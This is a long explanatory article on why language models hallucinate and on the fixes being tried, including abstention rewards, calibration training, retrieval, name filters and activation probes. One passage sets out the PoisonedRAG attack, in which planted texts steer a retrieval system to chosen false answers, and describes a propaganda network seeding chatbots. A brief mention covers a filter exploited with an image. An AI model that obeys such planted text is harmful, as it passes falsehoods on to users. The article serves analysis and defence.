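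Their training method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for its group. In the earlier birthday example, the group had one right date, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under the new reward its average is −0.625, so "I don't know" scores above average and training makes it more likely. If six attempts had been right and one wrong, the average would have been 0.625, and training would have made "I don't know" less likely. The same reward therefore teaches a model to decline hard questions and answer easy ones.

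The team trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 billion, then tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

| Model and setting | Reward for "I don't know" | Right | False | Declined | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
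| Llama, no documents | −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Llama, no documents | 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Llama, documents | −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Llama, documents | 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |
| Qwen, no documents | −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen, no documents | 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Qwen, documents | −1 | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 51% |
| Qwen, documents | 0 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 28% |

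The neutral reward lowered the rate of false answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and the rate of right answers by 6 to 10 points. It also did better than an older approach, in which developers find questions that a model fails in all of 256 attempts and train it to answer those with "I don't know". When Qwen answered without documents, the older approach produced about as many false answers (11.3%) as the neutral reward but only half as many right ones (9.8%).

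Even so, between 28% and 41% of the answers the models gave were false. This is partly because of the reward. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, so a model gains on average by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A user who relies on those answers probably expects better odds. But the target doesn't explain all the false answers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Llama without documents gave right answers to 8.2% of questions and false ones to 16.0%. It would have earned a higher reward by declining every question, so it must have misjudged how likely its answers were to be right.

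### Training models to state their confidence

A single target cannot suit both film trivia and drug doses. A more flexible approach is to train a model to give its confidence as a number, so that users or software can set the cut-off afterwards. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

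If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating confidence $q$ gives an expected reward of $1.2q - q^2$. This is highest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.36. Claiming certainty would give only 0.2. In general, honestly stating confidence $c$ gives an expected reward of $c^2$, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone lacks this incentive, and a model could get full marks by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

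The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions they had removed some or all of the relevant ones. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers. An ordinary correctness reward produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. The new reward reduced the error to 0.03, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%.

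On six other sets of questions, however, the calibration error was still 0.21, which means that stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. The error after ordinary reward training was much worse, at 0.46. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

A well-calibrated model can still be bad at deciding when to abstain. If 62% of a model's answers are right and it states 62% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but no confidence cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A second measure, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, captures how well a model separates the two. Random guessing scores 0.50. On HotpotQA the trained model had excellent calibration but scored only 0.69 on this measure.

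Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, putting a randomly chosen confidence target in each training prompt and rewarding the model according to that target. This failed in preliminary experiments, where the model refused to answer about equally often whatever the target, and too often even when errors carried no penalty. The researchers then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all possible targets. The resulting formula is the same as Damani and colleagues', so training with it in effect trains the model for every target at once.

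Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on mathematical problems. On problems from a 2024 competition, it had an accuracy of 75.5% and a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 70.5% and 0.22 after ordinary reward training. Although the model was not trained on factual questions, its calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.82 to 0.46, similar to that of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers conclude that models can learn calibration separately from facts.

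The SimpleQA result is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The model could answer only 5.8% of the questions correctly. With a confidence cut-off of 50%, it was right to answer or abstain on 54.0% of questions. At most 5.8 points of the remaining 46.0% can be correct answers that it withheld, so it gave false answers with at least 50% confidence to at least 40% of all questions. The corresponding figure before training was at least 79%, so a good part of the skill transferred from mathematics to facts, but a user would still receive far more false answers than true ones.

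### Do hedges match confidence, and do readers heed them?

Wachter and colleagues observed in 2024 that chatbot answers rarely indicate how confident the reader should be, and added that language models have no internal conception of expertise or confidence. But the training results would be hard to explain if models contained no usable information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were right. This information is imperfect, and models do not express it reliably unless developers train them to.

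Studies that Damani and colleagues review found that models tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are. Longer reasoning made this worse in some experiments, but in others models improved when they examined their own reasoning. Training models to reason often made them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

Wu and colleagues compared several commercial models from 2025 and found large differences in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. On difficult mathematical problems, most models' accuracy hardly varied with their stated confidence, but GPT-5 and o4-mini were right more often when they said they were more confident. On SimpleQA, calibration error was 0.10 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before answering, and 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A statement such as "I'm 90% sure" can therefore be informative from one chatbot and nearly worthless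 from another. Uninformative figures add to the problem because their precision makes guesses look more reliable than they are.

All these tests use numbers, and people seldom talk that way. Kalai and colleagues note that "I'm 1/365 certain" would be an odd thing to say about a birthday. They suggest that a model could instead give the most useful answer that meets the confidence target. If it is unsure of the exact date, it could say "sometime in autumn". It could also ask a question or leave out a doubtful detail, though the omission can make the answer misleading.

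For longer answers, Wu and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence score for each step of a mathematical solution, so that software can highlight the doubtful steps. The training reward depended only on the final result and the lowest confidence score, which encouraged the model to identify its weakest step. After training, a correct step had a 79% chance of getting a higher score than an incorrect one, up from 62%. Both percentages depend on GPT-5's judgement of which steps were correct.

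A hedged answer may fall outside the definition of careless speech. If a chatbot replies, "I think she was born in 1931, but I'm only about half sure", an average user would not take the date as settled, so the answer does not meet the form condition. Developers could therefore easily comply with the definition by having a model hedge everything, but users could not then tell which answers to check. Kalai and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. Such a model is perfectly calibrated but useless. Hedging also does not fix other defects. An account of the self based only on Western philosophers is still one-sided if the model adds that it is fairly confident.

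The training experiments scored answers against reference answers or with automatic judges, so they cannot show whether people act on a hedge. Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be better to withhold an unlikely answer than to label it, because some users disregard warnings of low confidence. Wachter and colleagues cite psychological experiments suggesting that people find fast, confident speech more persuasive. If the same is true of chatbots, hedging will make them less convincing. That is desirable when an answer is doubtful, but a company competing for users may not want it.

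### The costs of abstaining

The most common objection is that users want answers. Kate Soule, a director of technical product management for IBM's Granite language models, said on the podcast *Mixture of Experts* that a model that says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either, according to IBM Think. In *TruthRL*, the models trained with a neutral reward declined between 37% and 69% of the questions. These were small models taking difficult tests, and a larger model would know more and need to decline less. But the rate also depends on the confidence target. A developer who wants 95% of answers to be right must accept more refusals than one who is content with 50%, unless the model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly.

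Estimating confidence also takes computation. The check that Kalai and colleagues tested runs the model three times instead of once, to produce two answers and compare them. Damani and colleagues' model wrote 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 after ordinary reward training, because it analysed its uncertainty before stating a figure. When they told it to skip the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The extra computation is therefore modest for short answers and isn't a strong objection.

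A more serious difficulty is that a model can be confidently wrong. A misconception repeated in the training text tends to come out the same on every attempt, so comparing two answers will not catch it. Rewards for calibration can help by penalising confident misconceptions, but only on subjects for which developers have reliable reference answers. In the experiments, calibration worsened outside the subjects used in training.

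### Incentives or design?

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of training objectives and test incentives, not an inherent deficiency of language models. Wachter and colleagues blame the models' design, because they think models produce true statements only incidentally. They also blame incentives, writing that truthfulness is only one of many performance measures, alongside helpfulness, profitability and customer adoption, and that human raters reward an assertive tone. Both groups therefore think developers reward the wrong behaviour, but they disagree about how much hallucination would remain if developers stopped.

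*TruthRL* comes close to a direct test. The two versions of each model had the same pretraining and differed only in the reward for "I don't know". For Llama without documents, changing that reward cut false answers from 63.3% to 20.5%. About two-thirds of the false answers therefore came from the incentive to guess, and removing them required no change of design. The remaining third persisted even though the reward penalised false answers. These fit the argument from design better, because the model lacked the facts and its confidence did not indicate reliably enough when it lacked them.

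Pretraining is harder to change. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers behind the incentives argument, told IBM Think that during this stage developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. He warned that this might damage the model in other ways, since nobody fully understands why ordinary pretraining works so well.

The evidence about leaderboards is less direct than the evidence about training rewards. Kalai and colleagues show that binary scoring favours models that guess, but they do not show that developers have rejected better methods because of it. OpenAI, where Kalai and Nachum work, decides for itself which behaviour to reward in training. It released GPT-5-mini although the model's accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than o4-mini's, so a developer can evidently resist pressure from leaderboards. Changing the benchmarks would make this easier for every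 developer.

Abstention training also weakens the fourth premise of the argument from design, which is that a complete repair requires an exhaustive body of truth. Developers need reference answers for only a sample of questions to train a model this way. This works for questions with one short answer, but a model that declined every question without an agreed answer would refuse much of what people ask.

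## Retrieval: answering from fetched documents

A model that lacks a fact can look it up instead of declining to answer. Retrieval therefore addresses the errors that Kalai and colleagues attribute to rare facts, and it gives the system real documents to cite. It also adds steps at which an answer can go wrong. Wachter and colleagues reproduce a notice for the Bing chatbot in which Microsoft acknowledged that material on the web may be inaccurate and that the chatbot would sometimes misrepresent what it found.

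### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult with liver disease. In a typical system, the model first decides whether to search. It may assign high confidence to the usual adult maximum of 4 grams, answer without searching, and omit that people with liver disease may need less.

A good decision requires the model to recognise gaps in its knowledge, which is hardest for subjects that appear only a few times in its training text. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented works but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure works, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training text, enough to encourage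 a guess.

If the model decides to search, it writes a query. The query "Paracetamol maximum daily dose" leaves out the liver disease, so most results will give the dose for healthy adults. A query can also repeat a user's mistake, such as the belief that Boris Johnson had faced an indictment.

Software then ranks the results. Web search engines combine many signals, while systems with their own document collection often compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For a query $q$ and a passage $d$, the usual measure is

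$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert} ,$$

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The formula measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the query. It has no term for whether the passage is correct, up to date or written by someone qualified, so a pharmacy's blog post can rank above a clinical guideline.

Next, the system extracts text from the pages it has chosen. It may pass only short excerpts to the model, and these can omit a warning in a table or footnote. Some systems cannot open PDF files, the format of many guidelines and research papers.

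The model then writes an answer using the question, the excerpts and what it learned in training. The excerpts make statements that agree with them more probable but don't rule out others, so the model may combine a page's advice about liver disease with the figure of 4 grams from its training.

Finally, the system attaches citations. Wachter and colleagues explain that models do this badly without retrieval because the training data usually contain the text of a web page but not its address, so a model can learn the address only from other documents that link to the page. Retrieval largely solves this problem because the software records the pages it fetches. But the model still has to match sentences to pages, and it can cite a real guideline for a dose that the guideline does not contain.

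If each of these six steps independently succeeded 95% of the time, all six would succeed for only about 74% of questions. Real systems can do better because they can search again after a poor result, and a model can sometimes answer correctly without the documents.

### Whether sources exist and whether they support the claims

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark that tests the result of the whole process. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. They based the research questions on papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. A second language model read each conversation and wrote two follow-up questions. Each question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

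In the first three subjects, software picked claims from the answers and checked whether each cited source exists and is referenced correctly. It also opened the source's full text, including PDFs, to check whether it supports the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For example, one model cited a real paper about SimpleQA and claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. For programming, the software looked for packages and functions that don't exist, and counted the whole response as a hallucination if it found even one.

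To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. They tested two models both with and without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. Both were among the leading models at the end of 2025.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
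|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But with search, Opus did slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases. Better models also help, since the average rate without search was 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano and 53.8% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning helped less consistently. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot.

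For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

| Model | Reference wrong or invented | Claim not supported by the source | Unsupported share of claims with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
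| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

Both models seldom gave false references once they could search. But even when GPT-5.2 cited a source correctly, the source failed to support the claim about half the time. Search removed many errors that readers can find quickly, so a larger share of the remaining errors were the subtle ones that worry Wachter and colleagues most. A reader who only checked that each source exists would have caught 46% of Opus's hallucinated claims without search and 24% with it. For GPT-5.2, the figures would have been 37% and 12%.

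Part of the problem is that the models could not directly open PDFs they found through search, so they often cited research papers they had not read in full. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 found more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why Opus's claims were better supported. If so, a model can do better on this test by citing a readable summary instead of the original research. The researchers expect more computation and better document reading to reduce such errors, but they are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

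In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose with each turn of a conversation, because each new answer builds on the earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, the rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

These percentages measure how often a claim is not supported by its source, so a true claim can count as a hallucination, and a false one can pass if its source contains the same mistake. The questions are also much harder than average. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the maximum, since about 3% of that test's questions are faulty. In a sample of just over 120 claims, the checking software agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about support, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. An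 error of this size could shift a rate of 30% considerably, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

A system can give a wrong answer because it misread the right page or because it never found an adequate one. *Sufficient Context* (2024), by Joren and co-authors, separates these cases according to whether the fetched documents contain enough information to infer an answer. A language model then sorts the responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations.

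Large models mostly answered correctly when the documents were sufficient. When the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, gave wrong answers far more often with insufficient documents than with none. Irrelevant or partial evidence can therefore be worse than no evidence, because it makes a model more likely to answer without giving it the information it needs to answer correctly.

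The distinction helps developers decide what to repair. Suppose a system finds sufficient documents for 80% of questions and then answers wrongly 5% of the time, but answers wrongly 60% of the time when the documents are insufficient. The overall rate of wrong answers is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.16 .$$

Reading the documents perfectly would reduce this only to 12%, whereas declining to answer whenever the documents were insufficient would reduce it to 4%. But a strict rule of declining would also withhold the correct answers that models sometimes give from memory, or from memory and a partial document together.

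Legal research tools can make errors even when their source documents are good. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial tools that answer lawyers' questions from professionally maintained databases of cases and statutes. One supplier had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations. The researchers put about 200 questions to each tool and counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim.

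By that measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of responses and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, did so in 43%. Ask Practical Law AI had a lower rate partly because it gave incomplete responses, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions. The tests are from 2024, so the figures do not describe the tools' current versions.

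The advertisement may still have been literally accurate, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the answer. A real case can also be out of date. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. Older judgments that apply the test are genuine, come from authoritative sources and are closely related to the question, so a similarity score gives no reason to reject them. A lawyer knows to check whether a later court has overruled a case, but a retrieval system can do this only if it has separate information about later rulings and uses it.

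Most of the legal questions in Fan and colleagues' benchmark come from the same collection. With search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 33.0% of legal claims and GPT-5.2 in 35.6%. The similarity to Westlaw's 33% is a coincidence, because Magesh and colleagues counted whole responses and Fan and colleagues counted individual claims. But both results are evidence against the idea that lack of access to documents is the main obstacle in law.

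### Unreliable pages

Retrieval from the open web also brings back the problem of unchecked text. Even if a developer filters the training data carefully, the model may read an anonymous blog when a user asks a question. Fan and colleagues deliberately don't count repeating a source's errors as hallucination, so a model that accurately reports a false page does well on their test.

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, leading models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, answered almost none correctly. The researchers selected those questions for their difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It does show that a search tool offers little protection against wrong answers when the model has to decide which of several pages to believe.

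NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. For each claim it asks a neutral question, one that assumes the claim is true, and one written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. It compared ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
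| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events that they had previously declined. In 2024, about 26% of the answers they did give repeated the falsehood. If they had answered every question with the same accuracy, the overall rate would have been 26% instead of 18%. Nearly half of the increase to 35% therefore came from answering more questions, and the rest from lower accuracy. Two of the three question types push chatbots towards the false claim, so 35% is not the error rate for an ordinary user's news questions. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that those companies need the ratings.

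*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used more ordinary questions and a broader standard. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was properly sourced, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. These criteria cover more of the defects of careless speech than checking only whether statements are true.

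The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death, an error that a single successful search would have prevented. The assistants declined only about 0.5% of questions. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% within the year. Broadcasters may judge these assistants strictly because they compete with them for audiences, but they know their own articles well enough to notice when a summary changes the meaning.

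People can also publish pages in the hope that a retrieval system will find them. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *PoisonedRAG* with two-part texts. One part was designed to match a particular question so that the software would rank the text highly, and the other to lead the model to a chosen false answer. Repeating the question was enough for the first part. With five such texts for each target question, in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

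False text planted in training data is mixed with everything else on the subject, but a retrieval system uses only a handful of passages for each answer, so five planted ones can make up most of its input. The attack is harder on the open web, where search engines also rank pages by their site's reputation. The operator of a retrieval system can delete a bad page immediately, whereas removing its influence from a model's weights requires further training.

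Researchers dispute how often planted pages mislead commercial chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of sites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, many repeating Russian propaganda. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the network.

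The studies used different questions, but the second study's explanation fits both sets of results. Chatbots mostly cited the network on narrow subjects that reliable publications had written little about. A developer can block known propaganda sites, and probably should, but blocking them does not add reliable sources on those subjects. If the next most relevant page is also unreliable, the system has to detect that it lacks a good source and decline to answer. Restricting searches to a short list of approved publications would reduce the risk further, but it would also narrow the range of views that answers can draw on.

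### Letting the user supply the text

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "zero-shot translation", in which scientists use models only to convert material they have already vetted. A scientist might ask for a conclusion based on notes, or for code that draws a graph from a table. "Zero-shot" means the user gives no worked examples of the task. Wachter and colleagues still recommended the method in 2024 as a way to minimise hallucinations.

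When the user supplies the document, the model does not have to decide whether to search, write a query or choose between sources, all steps at which retrieval can fail. The user also knows where the information came from and can more easily check the output, because they have the text in front of them. The model can still make mistakes when it composes the output.

Summarisation tests measure how often models make statements that their source documents do not support. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has maintained a public leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise supplied documents, and a detector estimates what share of the summaries contain unsupported statements. The best models eventually had rates below 2%. The company judged that the test no longer distinguished well between the many models clustered near the top and replaced it with a harder one.

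The replacement test, from November 2025, uses longer documents from fields including law, medicine and finance. Several leading reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10% on it. The models had not become worse, but the low rates on the old test came from short, easy texts. A scientist who asks for a summary of a long technical report should expect a rate closer to the new ones.

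These figures are far better than those for open questions with search. Vectara counts summaries with at least one unsupported statement, while Fan and colleagues count individual claims. If a summary contains ten claims and errors are independent, a rate of 10% per summary is about 1% per claim, compared with about 30% for Opus 4.5 on research questions with search. This difference overstates the benefit of supplied text, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and asked for detailed, cited answers. But a model should make fewer errors when it has the right document and only has to restate it.

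The measurements depend on automatic detectors, which also make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's attempt to improve these detectors by giving a language model human-labelled examples of hallucinations. It covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from structured data, the last of which is very close to what Mittelstadt and colleagues had in mind.

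An unsupported statement in a summary can still be true. Fan and colleagues argue that tests for such statements partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the supplied text. A model that adds a correct date from memory fails the test without misinforming anyone. In zero-shot translation, adding the date is still a failure, because the user has vetted the document but not the model's memory.

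A developer could let the model only select passages, which ordinary software would then copy word for word. These quotations cannot misstate the source, but they can mislead if the model leaves out a sentence that qualifies them. The usual tests of summaries also miss such omissions, because they check for unsupported claims and a summary that drops a qualification contains none. If the source is wrong, a faithful quotation or summary will repeat the error.

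The main limitation of zero-shot translation is that the user must already have a reliable text. That is realistic for a scientist turning results into a readable paragraph, or for a hospital that restricts its staff chatbot to its own guidelines. The person asking about paracetamol and liver disease usually has no guideline at hand, and would need to know which one to trust before the method could help.

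## Guardrails, detectors and checkers

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and filter its answers before they reach the user. Software can block an answer if it breaks a fixed rule, if signals from the model suggest that it is guessing, if a second model flags it, or if it fails a test that involves no language model. Each method removes only the errors it can detect.

### Instructions and blocked names

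The simplest guardrail is a system instruction, text that the developer puts in front of every conversation. Like any other part of a prompt, it makes some continuations more probable and others less so, but it rules none out. When Kalai and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3 to give a birthday only if it knew the date, the model still gave three wrong dates.

A hard-coded filter is stricter. It is ordinary software that searches the text for forbidden content and ends the answer if it finds any. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" stopped any conversation it appeared in. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, two American law professors, and Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

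Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed corporate misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica infers that complaints about invented facts probably explain the other blocked names too. The evidence for this is mixed. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and had never heard from the company. Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list. OpenAI said one of its tools had blocked David Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted the block.

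The filter did not change the model, and the names caused no errors for programmers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It prevented ChatGPT from making false statements about Hood by name, but it also blocked true ones, and filtering a common name affects many people. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a David Mayer. Outsiders could also exploit the filter, as Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, did when he stopped a session with an image that contained the name in barely legible type.

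In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained about OpenAI to Austria's data protection authority because ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the person concerned. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI could block output about him but could not correct the date, although the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

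A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as the convicted murderer of two of his children. The invented story named his real home town, according to Fortune (2025). TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that ChatGPT no longer called him a murderer once it could search the web, but that noyb believes the false information remains in the system. This is hard to establish, because the model may have made up the story while answering, as it makes up birthdays, in which case its weights contain no false record to delete. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the complaint, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

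Canadian privacy commissioners made a similar criticism in 2026, finding that users could not access, correct or delete personal data about themselves (Engadget, *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*). OpenAI now masks details such as names and phone numbers in its training text. This should make a model less likely to reveal real details, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing them when a user asks about someone missing from that text.

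### Measuring how much answers vary

A filter works only against falsehoods or names that somebody has listed in advance. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that needs no such list. It relies on the fact that guesses tend to change from one attempt to the next. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The researchers call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations".

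The method has three steps.

1. Software asks the model the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. A language model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group.
3. Software works out the probability $p_c$ of each group $c$ and calculates the semantic entropy,

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

A simpler version, which works about as well, sets $p_c$ to the share of the ten answers in group $c$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, even if their wording varies. If six give G12C and four give G12D, it is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$. If all ten have different meanings, it is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. When the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can decline to answer, warn the user or search for documents.

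The researchers tested six models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on five sets of questions. On average, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time. Three alternatives each reached about 69% or 70%: entropy calculated from exact wording, the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

Variation in a model's answers is an imperfect sign of error. One model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998". The software put these into different groups and so flagged a correct answer. A request to name any French river would cause the same problem, since ten different answers could all be right.

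Consistent errors are a more serious limitation. If a model claims in all ten answers that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the entropy is 0, as it would be for a well-known truth. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024).

### Reading a model's internal activations

Asking every question ten times is expensive. A probe is a cheaper detector that uses numbers the model computes anyway. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. For a token with activations $h$, a simple probe calculates

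$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}} ,$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, references and similar details. They had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. The resulting probes can mark suspect words while the model is still writing. A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

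The table shows the share of errors each method caught in the output of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of correct items. In the mathematics test, an item is a whole solution.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
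| Trivia questions | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 40% | 69% | 65% |

The medical and mathematical results are encouraging because the training data came from neither test. They contrast with Farquhar and colleagues' finding that a classifier trained on activations did worse than semantic entropy, especially on questions unlike those in its training data. A likely reason is the amount of training data. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 examples from each set of questions, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers and labelled individual details in the long ones.

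*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a hallucination detector that uses no labelled data. It measures how strongly the activations for an answer depend on those for the question, on the hypothesis that this dependence weakens when a model hallucinates. The detector did slightly better on average than the best method based on repeated answers, and took about half the computing time.

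Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes ready for use. Many false statements, such as the reply about a scandal around Boris Johnson's supposed indictment, wrongly connect real people and events, so they contain no invented name to find. The researchers also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without this check, Llama 3.3 attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The check improved accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but any meaningful reduction in false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

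### Do the signals amount to a grasp of truth?

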